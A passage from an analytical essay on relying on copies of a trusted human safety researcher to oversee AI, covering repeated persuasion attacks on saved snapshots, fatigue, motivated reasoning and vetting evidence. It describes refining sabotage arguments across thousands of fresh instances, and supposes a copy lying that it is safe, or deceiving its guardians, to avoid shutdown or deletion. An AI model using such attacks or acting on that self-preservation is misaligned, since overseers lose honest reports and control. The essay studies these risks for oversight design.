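It is hard to say when Collin should have known better. He needed help, and Tan's work was good. A maintainer suspicious enough to turn Tan away would probably have turned away many honest volunteers too. Exhaustion made Collin easier to push, but he wouldn't have discovered Tan's plan even if he had been well rested, because for most of that time there was little in the code to find. Freund had an easier task because he only had to notice that the computer was slow, without judging what sort of person Tan was.

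### What copying adds

A perfect copy of Collin would have been just as likely to trust Tan after the same two years. But the copy's developers can save it in a particular state, called a snapshot, and start any number of identical instances from there. If each instance runs for one afternoon, nobody can spend two years befriending it.

But an instance that forgets past encounters loses any wariness it has learned, as well as any trust. In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues found that people became warier of Claude over time. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point of that lead with each question. After a quiz taker had confidently seen through one of its false arguments, Claude's success rate fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The decline was mostly on questions where Claude was arguing for the wrong answer, so people seem to have become better at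 spotting bad advice and not just less willing to listen. If they had forgotten everything between questions, they would have trusted Claude as much each time as they did at the start.

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt to deceive a fresh instance succeeds. If every attempt starts from the same snapshot, earlier failures make no difference, and the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

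1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the researcher would fall for one attempt in a thousand, 3,000 fresh attempts have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. As a rule of thumb, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs about 3/*p* attempts to reach 95%.

| Fresh attempts | Chance of success if *p* is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of success if *p* is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
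| 3,000 | 95% | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

Remembering failed attempts can make a researcher much harder to deceive through repetition. If the first attempt had a 0.1% chance of success and each failure halved the chance for the next, even an endless series of attempts would have only about a 0.2% chance of succeeding, because 0.1% + 0.05% + 0.025% and so on adds up to 0.2%.

Real people probably don't learn that fast. Ho and colleagues found that 56% of hospital employees had clicked on at least one phishing email by the eighth month, the same figure we would expect if every employee had kept the first month's 9.7% chance of clicking. The match is partly luck, because the emails varied and some employees clicked far more readily than others, but it hardly suggests that the staff were becoming much more careful. Someone who ignores a phishing email may never know it was a trick.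 A safety researcher who noticed a stranger trying to talk her into sabotage would be more likely to remember it and tell her colleagues.

The formula also assumes that *p* is really the same for every attempt. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that no attempt of a certain kind would work on her, and a 50% chance that one in 500 would. The average is still one in 1,000, but the chance that at least one of 3,000 attempts will work is only about 50%.

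But a clever attacker would read the failed conversations and keep whatever came closest to working, rather than make 3,000 unrelated attempts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried a mild version of this when they trained a model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would persuade a listener most. Choosing replies this way raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to 9. Someone with a snapshot could test each reply on a separate instance instead of predicting its effect, continue from whichever conversation went best, and end up with an argument that also worked on every other instance. If the copy were built on a language model, it might be vulnerable in other ways too, because language models also sometimes give in to techniques that people use to persuade each other.

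All of this requires a stolen snapshot, or at least the freedom to send thousands of messages to fresh instances. An attacker who had to email the company each time would find this much harder, as long as someone there was reading the emails.

### Letting the guardians go first

The people responsible for the copy, its guardians, also have the snapshot, so they can look for successful attacks before anyone else does. Christiano has suggested something like this for his own scheme. He estimated that ten people could write about two million test messages a year, and that messages written as attacks might succeed 10 to 1,000 times as often as random ones. He therefore thought it would be easy to test whether 100 million random messages would include one that turned a careful person against the people she was working for, and he would be surprised if they did.

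The guardians can use the same arithmetic. If three million independent attempts all fail, the guardians can be 95% confident that *p* is below about one in a million. Such testing also removes some of the attacker's advantage that worried Wei Dai, because the guardians can see which approaches work as easily as the attacker can.

But the result only covers the kinds of attempt that the guardians made, and an attacker will look for others. Christiano felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ random messages containing no attack and quite unsafe relying on 10³⁰, but he didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear. He also hoped to reduce the danger by breaking complicated messages into simpler pieces.

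When the guardians find an attack that works, they can explain it to the copy and save a new snapshot. The copy would then remember more attacks than any human has faced. It might also learn more from them than the hospital staff did, because a conscientious researcher would presumably spend more than ten seconds on the explanation. But the new snapshot would be in a slightly different state of mind, so the guardians would have to test it again and check that it hadn't become suspicious of everybody, including colleagues with good arguments.

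Sometimes the guardians wouldn't know whether they had found an attack. If the copy reads a forty-page argument and decides that one of the company's safety tests is worthless, it may have been fooled, or it may have discovered a serious problem. To find out, the guardians would have to judge the argument themselves, and they may be no better at this than the researcher is. But no argument should persuade the copy to do certain things, such as send an unreleased model to a stranger, so the guardians can count any such act as a failure without judging the argument.

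## Which errors would remain in a copy that is always rested?

The guardians also choose when to save the copy. If the researcher is sharpest at ten in the morning after a good night's sleep, they can save her then. Every instance will start work feeling as she did at that moment, which no employer has been able to arrange for a human being.

A copy that is always rested would avoid some of the trusted person's errors, but it would still make those that come from her character or interests. Tiredness, hunger, a cold and a row at breakfast are temporary, and the errors they cause stop when they pass. But after a night's sleep, she will be just as proud of a method she invented, and just as keen for her employer's new model to turn out safe.

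Suppose she is rested for 80% of her working hours and gets 1% of her decisions wrong in that time. For the other 20% she is tired and gets 3% wrong. Her average error rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.4%.

A perfect copy that always works rested gets 1% wrong. Its error rate is more than a quarter lower than the original person's average, although it still does exactly what she would do in its situation. How much a real copy would gain depends on how often the original is tired and how much worse she performs when tired.

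### Tired doctors

Interns, or first-year doctors, typically work the longest hours of any trainees in American hospitals. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) compared two schedules in two intensive care units in Boston. On the traditional schedule, interns worked through every third night, in shifts of 24 hours or more. The new schedule limited shifts to about 16 hours and cut the planned working week from about 80 hours to just over 60. Each intern worked the traditional schedule in one unit and the new one in the other, and the researchers randomly chose which unit used which schedule. Doctors followed the interns day and night and recorded their mistakes.

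The interns made 136 serious errors per 1,000 days of patient care on the traditional schedule and 100 on the new one. Serious diagnostic errors were 5.6 times as common on the traditional schedule, though the numbers were small (24 against 3). The observers knew which schedule each intern was on, which may have affected what they noticed, but the doctors who classified the errors didn't. The study was too small to show whether fewer patients came to harm.

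Almost three-quarters of the errors remained when interns worked the better schedule. They still worked 16-hour shifts, so a fully rested copy would probably do better. But rested people also make mistakes like those of two interns in the study, one who ordered ten times the right dose of a drug and another who was about to drain fluid from the wrong side of a patient's chest.

A larger trial had the opposite result. In *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (2020), doctors in training at six sites made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days without the long shifts and 79 with them. But the doctors on shorter shifts had an average of 8.8 patients each, compared with 6.7 for the others, and the difference in errors disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. The 2004 study had kept the workload constant. According to Brigham and Women's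 Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*, the units with the heaviest workloads beforehand did worst under the new schedule.

In *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025) reviewed 108 studies of such reforms, most at high risk of bias. They found no significant effect on complications. Deaths were somewhat less common after many of the reforms, but not in the randomised trials.

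Hospitals rarely reduce doctors' tiredness without changing something else. When one doctor goes home earlier, another has to take on more patients or take over patients she doesn't know. Copies could avoid the extra workload, because the company can start another instance if it has the computing power, but they would still have to hand over work. In the 2004 study, the interns who arrived for the night often didn't know the history of patients admitted during the day. A fresh instance is well rested, but it similarly knows nothing of what the last instance learned.

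Laboratory experiments can separate the effects of sleep loss from those of workload. In one set of experiments on 48 healthy adults, some spent four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks, while others went three nights without any sleep. Those limited to four or six hours got steadily worse at every mental task, until some did as badly as people who had gone two nights without sleep. They hardly noticed the decline, and their ratings of how sleepy they felt rose at first and then almost levelled off while their performance kept falling.

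The guardians should therefore choose a snapshot by testing the researcher rather than asking her whether she feels fresh. If she has slept six hours a night for two weeks, she may say she does and be wrong, and every instance would start with the same sleep debt and false confidence.

Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004) found in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss* that how badly a person copes with lost sleep is also partly a stable trait. A perfect copy would inherit this trait, so if the original performs much worse after a bad night, any instance that runs for long enough will too.

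### The hungry judges

The most famous evidence that experts tire within a day comes from Israeli parole boards. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, examined 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges, mostly on requests for parole. Two food breaks divided each judge's day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the share returned to about 65% after a break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions had tired the judges, and that a tired judge takes the easy option of leaving the prisoner where he is.

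Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that the order of cases wasn't random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session, and they were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they took lawyers into account, but they didn't report whether it was still as large.

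Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, thought the fall in the judges' approvals was suspiciously big. It was more than twice the size psychologists usually call large, while a test of mental depletion in 23 laboratories had found an effect close to zero. He showed that a judge who never tired could produce much of the same pattern.

Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, and refusals took 5.2. Suppose a judge wants to finish by lunchtime and puts off any case that looks too long for the time left. In Glöckner's simulation, 46% of the refusals would still fit into the last five minutes, but only 12% of the favourable cases would. The last cases before lunch would therefore be mostly refusals, and the postponed cases, which are more often favourable, would come first afterwards.

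The simulated judge's approvals fell from about 45% to almost zero, although every ruling was correct. A drop this large requires the judge to guess how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say the real judges knew nothing about the next case in advance. Without such guesses, the drop shrank to about 15 percentage points, and it appeared only because Glöckner, like Danziger and colleagues, had left out the last 5% of cases in each session. He estimated that these effects explain a drop of between 15 and 45 points. They don't easily explain why approvals were also so high first thing in the morning.

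Two of the original researchers later joined a study of new data from the same setting, *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025). Across 804 rulings, approvals fell from about 60% to about 30% over a session. Lawyers didn't account for the fall, and the researchers saw little sign that judges were managing their time as Glöckner had suggested. They also estimated that early release made prisoners less likely to return to prison, so the extra refusals late in a session may have done harm.

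Hunger is a doubtful explanation, because Muslim judges in Pakistan and India appear to become more lenient when they fast for longer during Ramadan, with acquittals rising by about 10% for each extra hour of fasting. Wu (2025) reproduced this result in *A Computational and Robustness Reproduction of "Ramadan Fasting Increases Leniency in Judges"* and found that it held under most changes to the analysis, but not under every method of estimating the margin of error.

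There is also good evidence against a general decline over the working day. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, collected records of 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses judge how urgently each caller needs care. They planned their analysis before seeing these data. In the early afternoon, nurses who had been working for six and a half hours took calls from the same queue as nurses who had just arrived. The nurses who had worked longer were no more likely to give the rating they usually gave for that kind of complaint, and their ratings were no more urgent. The researchers also found no difference between calls before and after breaks.

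*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* does report an effect among bank credit officers, who received cases in an effectively random order. So the effect may exist in some jobs and not in others. The parole judges probably become harsher as a session goes on, but by less than half as much as the famous graph suggests, and nobody has established why.

A rested start would therefore help most if the researcher is usually short of sleep, and may not help much if she sleeps well and works normal hours.

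### Starting from the best hour

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how operators could use a rested copy for each task. They would save an emulation regularly and find the moment when it worked best. For each short task, they would start an instance from that moment, let it do the task, then delete it and use the computing power for the next one. If a job needed background knowledge, an instance would first learn the material. The operators would then save it again and start the rest of the work from the new snapshot.

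Shulman was mainly interested in productivity, which he thought might rise severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. The method would also make the researcher more careful. If she has to check 200 records of a model's behaviour for signs of sabotage, she may be skimming by the sixth hour. If 200 rested instances of her each read one record, the last record gets as much attention as the first.

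Splitting the records among several instances would make some of the work worse. A person who reads all 200 might notice the same odd phrase in records 3 and 140, but no single instance would see both. The instances could leave notes for one another, but each would write down only what it thought was important.

Longer tasks would tire the copy again. Deciding whether to release a model could take weeks, because the researcher has to understand how it was built and argue with the people who built it. Shulman's extra snapshots help with this, but an instance that has just spent nine hours learning about a model is tired. An emulation could perhaps sleep, and the guardians could save it when it woke. A model trained only on the researcher's behaviour has no body to rest, but it might still produce tired work if its training included enough examples of hers and its prompt suggested that she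 had been up all night.

Choosing the best moment to copy the person is also hard, because a snapshot can do well on a test by luck. Suppose the guardians have 100 equally good snapshots, each of which would answer 90% of questions correctly, and they test each one on 20 questions. The chance of a perfect score is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so around a dozen snapshots will get one. The guardians would need far more questions to find a snapshot that was really better.

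If they test for speed and output, they may pick a morning when the researcher had just had a success and felt sure of herself. In that mood, she might be excellent at writing code but rather bad at noticing that the code was pointless.

Shulman points out that all copies of a saved emulation start with the same motives and loyalties. He sees this as an advantage, because operators could replace each copy before experience changed its values. But a snapshot also preserves the researcher's mistaken opinions. Suppose the guardians save her in March, when she is convinced that a certain test catches deceptive models. In June a colleague shows her a model that beats the test, and after resisting for a few weeks she changes her mind. Every copy they start from that snapshot in July still trusts the test. They can tell each copy about the colleague's model, but it has only an afternoon to change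 its mind, which took her weeks.

The researcher might also dislike the arrangement. Shulman expected it to suit emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared aim, and thought more self-concerned ones would prefer to escape. Some people might consider deletion no worse than forgetting an evening. If she isn't one of them, the arrangement that keeps her rested will also give her a motive to deceive the guardians.

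### Wanting an answer

Motivated reasoning means looking for evidence, or weighing it, in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. The person believes the result, so it isn't lying. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich observed that we ask whether we can believe a conclusion we like, but whether we must believe one we dislike.

Sleep doesn't obviously cure this. Finding the flaw in an unwelcome experiment takes concentration, and a rested person has more of it.

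Experts can favour a side even when they have only just joined it. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess offenders from the same case files. They led some of the experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the offenders higher scores on two standard measures of risk.

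The largest gap between the prosecution and defence experts' scores was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time. Not every expert leaned towards the side that was paying, and some of the gaps were much smaller. But the two groups had read the same files and had no prior reason to disagree about these offenders, so the difference must have come from which side hired them.

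Researchers who analyse data have more room to reach the answer they prefer. George Borjas and Nate Breznau studied this in *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2024), using an earlier project in which 158 researchers in 71 teams analysed the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The researchers first stated their own views on immigration policy. The teams then estimated 1,253 statistical models, with results from strongly negative to strongly positive. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support for welfare, and teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. Teams with strong views on either side also chose methods that other participants rated lower.

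This evidence is weaker than Murrie's, because nobody assigned the researchers their politics. Those who favour immigration might also have had different training or honest reasons to expect a different answer. Breznau and many of the participants had concluded in their report on the original project that prior beliefs barely predicted the results, and that more than 95% of the variation remained unexplained. Both findings can be true, because a slant can be real on average and still account for little of the difference between teams.

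The unexplained part is a separate worry for safety researchers. If competent people can get almost any answer from the same data without doing anything that looks improper, someone who wants a particular answer won't have to cheat to get it.

### Does being clever help?

Safety researchers are good with numbers, and one might hope that this protects them. In a well-known experiment on 1,111 American adults, Dan Kahan and colleagues found the opposite. They showed some people the results of a trial of a skin cream:

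| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75% improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't. At a glance, the cream seems to work because 223, the number of users who improved, is the biggest number. Other people saw the same numbers presented as evidence about whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime, and the researchers varied which conclusion the numbers supported.

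People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question, but on gun control they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. The gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome answers was about 45 percentage points among the most numerate partisans and about 25 points among the least numerate. Kahan called this motivated numeracy and proposed that people accept the obvious reading when they like it and do the arithmetic when they don't.

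The finding hasn't replicated well. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with an analysis they had planned in advance. People still tended to give the answer that suited their politics, but skill with numbers didn't reliably make this worse. When it did, the effect appeared only among the most skilled. So there isn't much reason to think that clever people are either especially prone to motivated reasoning or immune to it.

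It is also hard to be sure that the bias in such experiments comes from what people want. Someone who already has good evidence that gun bans work should carefully check a table that suggests they don't, just as a physicist should with a claim of perpetual motion. The extra checking is sensible if the original belief was sensible, but it becomes a problem if the person formed that belief by checking only the evidence she disliked.

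### Models that play a part

Software can show the same pattern without having anything to gain. Saloni Dash and colleagues tested this in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2025). They told eight language models to answer as people with various political and social traits, then gave them tasks from studies of humans. The models had to tell true headlines from false ones and, as in Kahan's experiment, judge numerical evidence about gun control.

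Models given a persona were up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones than the same models without one. Models given a political persona were up to 90% more likely to interpret evidence on gun control correctly when the right answer suited that persona's politics. Many of the effects were smaller. Instructions designed to remove the bias mostly failed.

The models weren't copies of particular people, and the persona would have misrepresented a conservative who reads gun statistics scrupulously. A model that imitates that person from a short description may add prejudices it associates with conservatives and leave out the person's own. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues built lacked some of the irrational habits of the people they imitated. So an imperfect imitation of the safety researcher could lack her tendency to favor her own method and still have a bias she has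 never had.

A perfect copy would have exactly her biases. It would also have them at ten in the morning, after a good night's sleep.

### Is my method safe?

Suppose the researcher invented a technique for detecting deception, and the company asks her whether it works well enough to rely on. There may be ten defensible ways to test it. If the technique is in fact no good, each test might still have a 10% chance of making it look good. Someone who chooses one test in advance will be misled 10% of the time. If the tests are independent, someone who keeps going until the technique passes will be misled with a probability of

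1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Real tests of one technique overlap, so the true figure would be lower. But she needn't be so crude as to try all ten. She only has to find good reasons to distrust the tests the technique fails. When it passes one, she stops looking for reasons to distrust that test because the work seems finished.

Her employer's model raises a similar problem. She may own shares in the company, and her friends have spent a year building the model. An instance that runs for one afternoon can't profit from a successful release, which might make it a little more impartial than she is, but it keeps every opinion she formed while she had a reason to want the model to succeed. It also knows whom it is working for, which was enough to sway some of Murrie's experts. If the guardians told it that it was working for the company's critics, they might shift its judgement the other way, but they wouldn't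 know whether they had overcorrected.

The copy might be at its worst when judging its own work, because the arguments would come from somebody who thinks exactly as it does. They would seem well put, and it would easily fill in any gaps. If it were asked whether copies like itself are safe to use, an honest "no" might lead the company to switch them all off, so a copy that wanted to go on existing would have a stronger motive to say "yes" than any shareholder would.

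Having to defend its verdict to a sceptical colleague might restrain the copy, as it might restrain her. The guardians can also measure the bias in a way that no manager of human researchers can. They can show the same test results to two instances from the same snapshot, telling one that the results concern her own method and the other that they concern a rival's. A human researcher would recognise the results the second time, but neither instance would know about the other. If the copy kept accepting results under her method's name that it rejected under the rival's, the guardians would learn roughly how much her pride affects her judgement, which she may never have known herself.

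## What does vetting establish about a person?

The guardians can run that test only after somebody has decided whom to copy. That decision depends on vetting, which means choosing whom to trust based on their record, references, interviews, tests and background investigation. Vetting can show how a person has behaved under the conditions she has worked in, but the guardians have to infer how she would behave as a copy.

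### What a clean record is worth

Suppose the safety researcher has had fifty real chances to steal something valuable with nobody watching, and never did. This is good evidence of honesty, but someone who gave in one time in twenty would still have about an 8% chance of resisting all fifty. She may also have resisted thousands of smaller temptations, such as rounding up a disappointing result. But she has never had the chance to seize her employer's computers with the help of a thousand copies of herself.

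A record also contains only what somebody noticed. If she had taken one of those fifty chances and got away with it, her file would look the same.

References depend on what colleagues are willing to write down. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes how American officers gave poor performers good reviews so that another command would take them. The army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan received only positive formal evaluations, even though he had defended suicide bombers to his colleagues for years before he shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009.

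### How often researchers cheat

Senior researchers have got through years of examinations, references and hiring committees. These select mostly for ability, but they also give many people the chance to notice dishonesty. Even so, some researchers make up data or manipulate data, materials or results.

Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, combined earlier surveys and found that about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once. When asked about colleagues, 14% said they knew of someone who had done so. Several people may have had the same colleague in mind, so this doesn't show that 14% of scientists cheat. According to *Research Misconduct in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, most of the surveys were American and the newest data came from 2005.

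People may be reluctant to admit misconduct even anonymously. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022) tried to address this in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, a survey of researchers in the Netherlands. They used randomised response, in which chance partly determines what each answer means. In one version, which *Research Misconduct* describes in a study of Iranian medical graduates, chance decides whether the respondent answers the sensitive question or a harmless one, so the researchers don't know which question a "yes" refers to.

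They can still estimate the overall rate. Suppose three-quarters of respondents get the question about fabrication, and the rest get a question to which half of people would say yes. If nobody had fabricated anything, 12.5% would still say yes. If 17% say yes, the estimated share of fabricators is

(17% − 12.5%) / 0.75 = 6%.

The Dutch survey estimated that 4.3% of researchers had fabricated data in the previous three years and 4.2% had falsified something. About 8.3% had done at least one of the two, roughly four times Fanelli's figure. The true rate may be lower, because the method is sensitive to mistakes. In the worked example, if an extra 3% of respondents said yes because they misread the instructions, the estimate would rise by four percentage points. The two Dutch figures also add up to almost exactly the combined one, as if hardly anybody had done both. That is odd, because I would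 expect people who invent data to be more likely than others to alter it. The margins of error are wide enough for this to be chance, but it may also be because some respondents said yes by mistake.

The low response rate could have made the estimate too high or too low. Only about 21% of those invited took part at the institutions where the researchers could calculate the rate, and we don't know whether cheats were more or less likely than others to reply.

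Professors had passed several rounds of university selection, but they reported fabrication or falsification at the same rate (8.9%) as doctoral candidates and other junior researchers. These estimates are rough, and professors may have had more opportunities to cheat, but the extra selection doesn't seem to have removed the cheats. Interviews might not do much better. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents averaged 6.1 for their own support of scientific norms, but only 4.2 when describing how their peers behaved. A committee that asks a candidate about her principles will probably hear which norms she supports, which may not match how she behaves.

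Lesser failings are much more common. About 51% of the Dutch respondents said they frequently engaged in at least one of 11 questionable practices, such as citing selectively or keeping poor notes. About 17% often failed to say enough about the flaws in their published studies. Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, surveyed 4,709 researchers in five countries and concluded that involvement in such practices was widespread but not systematic. They warn against confusing how many people have ever done something with how often it happens. Researchers also need to know which of these practices matter most, and Fanelli, Voodla and colleagues (2026), in *Questionable Research Practices*, used survey data to classify and rank them.

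A questionable practice by a safety researcher could be as dangerous as fraud. If she leaves a known weakness out of her report on a model, the company may release the model just as readily as if she had invented the results.

### People cleared for nuclear weapons

Employers look harder at character when the work is dangerous. Americans who handle nuclear weapons have to pass the military's Personnel Reliability Program. Abrams examined the program in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1991). The screening included a background investigation, a security clearance, a medical evaluation, a review of personnel files and an interview, but no standard psychological tests, and a doctor didn't always examine the candidate in person.

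Everyone in the programme had passed this screening, but the military still removed 5,128 of the programme's 119,625 members in 1975, or 4.3%. The rate peaked at 5.0% in 1978 and had fallen to 2.9% by 1990, when 1,900 of 66,510 people lost their certification. Abrams attributed the fall mostly to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. Over the whole period, the most common reasons for removal were drug abuse (30%), mental, physical or character traits that made someone unreliable (20%), and alcohol abuse (11%).

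These rates don't measure betrayal, since a guard who lost his post for smoking marijuana may never have considered stealing a warhead. Abrams inferred from the 1990 figure that at least 1,900 unstable people were working with nuclear weapons at any one time, but the 1990 figure counts only the people the programme caught that year, and the number it missed could be larger or smaller.

The screening programme missed some dangerous people. In July 1989, a certified missile technician from the Bangor submarine base in Washington State murdered an elderly couple after answering an advertisement they had placed. The navy reviewed his records and reportedly found no fault with the screening. The following January, another certified technician from the base shot dead two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk and then killed himself, according to the official account, which a lawyer for his family disputed.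 The navy later learned that he drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and had claimed to be a trained assassin, none of which anyone had reported to his superiors.

### Robert Hanssen

Hanssen joined the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) in 1976 and spent most of his career working against Soviet spies. He also spied for Moscow, on and off, from November 1979 until his arrest in February 2001. The fullest public account is *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) by the US Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, which conducted more than 200 interviews and questioned Hanssen at length.

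Robert Hanssen looked like a suitable FBI recruit. He had a master's degree in business administration, had qualified as an accountant, and had served four years in the Chicago police. The FBI's background investigation and interviews gave no sign that he was likely to become a spy. But the DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the flaws he brought with him probably mattered more than anything that happened to him as an agent. He was insecure, wanted to prove his intelligence, and had been fascinated by spying since he was young. The FBI could perhaps have discovered this, but many harmless people are also fascinated by spying.

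His later life seemed reassuring too. He had six children, went to mass every day and was strongly anti-communist. Colleagues saw no sign of a problem with drink, drugs or gambling.

In 1981 his wife caught him reading a message from Soviet military intelligence, and he stopped spying. He started again in 1985, this time for the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service. Over the next six years he gave it thousands of pages of secret documents and the names of people secretly working for the FBI. His information contributed to the execution of at least three of them.

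In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer, but the supervisor dismissed the warning. Colleagues saw Hanssen mishandle secrets for years, and some informally tried to limit what he could see, but nobody recorded these breaches in his personnel or security file. When he broke into colleagues' computers and began to worry about being caught, he told managers that he was exposing a security flaw, and they believed him.

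The FBI reinvestigated Hanssen's background only once in 25 years, in 1996. The investigators mainly interviewed people he had suggested, and they couldn't see his credit reports or personnel file. They found several warning signs and left them unresolved. Hanssen never took a lie detector test, although one might not have caught him. Bunn and Sagan point out that Aldrich Ames, who spied for Moscow inside the CIA, had passed his.

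By the 1990s the FBI was looking for a spy, but it spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer. Hanssen followed the investigation on the FBI's computer system, where he also searched for his own name to check whether he was a suspect. In 2000, information from a Russian source led the FBI to him. An operative undercover as his assistant then secretly took his digital planner, which contained the proof the FBI needed, according to the International Spy Museum's *Robert Hanssen's PalmPilot*. Agents arrested him two months before he was due to retire.

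If the FBI had copied Hanssen in 1978, the year before he began spying, the copy would have had no espionage on its record but every trait that led him to spy. Hanssen said he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of getting caught was very great, so the danger from the copy would have depended partly on how risky spying seemed where it worked.

### A researcher with a cause

Unlike Hanssen, who worked against the purpose of his job, Bruce Ivins may have killed people because he believed in the purpose of his. Ivins was an army microbiologist who helped develop an anthrax vaccine. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that he alone had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and PBS describes the case against him as largely circumstantial. KUNC (2011) reported that an independent panel found the scientific evidence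 alone could not prove his guilt.

Bunn and Sagan think that if Ivins did send the letters, he probably didn't intend to kill anyone and mainly wanted to renew interest in the threat of anthrax. According to a later psychological report, his mental health should have disqualified him from a security clearance when the army hired him in 1980. Yet the army granted him one in 2004, and CBS News reported that the army didn't require periodic reinvestigations until 2009.

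A safety researcher who thinks the public is too relaxed about AI might talk herself into staging a small disaster. An investigator looking for disloyalty would probably pass her, because she would be entirely loyal to the cause of safety.

### What a pass is worth

An invented example shows how much vetting can achieve even when it isn't perfect. Suppose 1% of candidates are unfit, and screening catches 80% of them while wrongly rejecting 10% of the rest. Of 10,000 candidates, 100 are unfit and 20 of those pass. The other 9,900 are fit and 8,910 of those pass. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something in the light of new evidence, tells us how likely someone who passed is to be unfit:

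P(unfit | pass) = (0.2 × 0.01) / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.22%.

Of the 8,930 people who passed, 20 were unfit. Screening therefore reduced the risk by more than three-quarters, from one in 100 to about one in 450. An organisation with 5,000 employees screened this way would still have about 11 who were unfit. A company that copied just one person would probably choose well, but if it didn't, every copy would have the same flaw.

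The result depends on how common unfitness is and how often screening catches it. The table keeps the 10% rate of wrongful rejection. Its last row uses the Dutch survey's figure, so it counts anyone who has fabricated or falsified research in the past three years as unfit.

| Unfit before screening | Unfit among those who pass, if screening catches 50% | If it catches 80% | If it catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
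| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.006% |
| 1% | 0.56% | 0.22% | 0.06% |
| 8.3% | 4.8% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

It is hard to know which column describes real vetting, because an unfit person who is never caught counts as a success.

Repeating the screening could help a lot. If a second round also caught 80% of the unfit people who reached it, only about one in 2,000 of those who passed both rounds would be unfit. But unfit people who passed the first round may be good at passing this kind of screening. Hanssen, for example, could probably have passed his entrance interview again every year.

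Warning signs have a similar weakness, because honest employees show them too. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 97% of the saboteurs had already worried their supervisors or colleagues. But if one employee in 1,000 is a saboteur and 5% of the honest ones also cause concern, only about 2% of the employees who cause concern are saboteurs. A manager who looks into every case will mostly be bothering innocent people, and may eventually stop investigating.

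### Watching people after they pass

Organisations with dangerous jobs keep checking people after hiring them. Staff in the Personnel Reliability Program must "meet and maintain" its standards (ClearanceJobs, 2025). The US Department of Energy required yearly supervisory, medical, management and security reviews for some sensitive posts before it created its own reliability programme in 2004. After Hanssen's arrest, the FBI added a lie detector test to its five-yearly reinvestigations and introduced random tests.

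These checks can catch people whom the original screening missed and people who have changed since. Leonid Smirnov had been a trusted employee at a Russian nuclear facility for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. If one in 1,000 of the people who passed in the invented example became unfit each year, within three years they would outnumber those who were unfit when they passed.

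Coercion can make even a reliable person dangerous. In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where opening the vault required two managers. They kidnapped the families of two managers and forced the men to help. Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of being part of the plot, but a court acquitted him.

Restarting from a snapshot would protect a copy from gradual change but not from blackmail, because the copy would remember the researcher's family and presumably still love them.

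Monitoring makes it hard to tell how well the vetting worked, just as supervision makes it hard to tell what the researcher's own clean record means. The Dutch researchers who thought reviewers were likely to detect questionable practices reported less fabrication and falsification, but honest people may simply have more faith in reviewers. Experiments that vary the monitoring give better evidence of how much it contributes to good conduct.

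### Choosing one person very carefully

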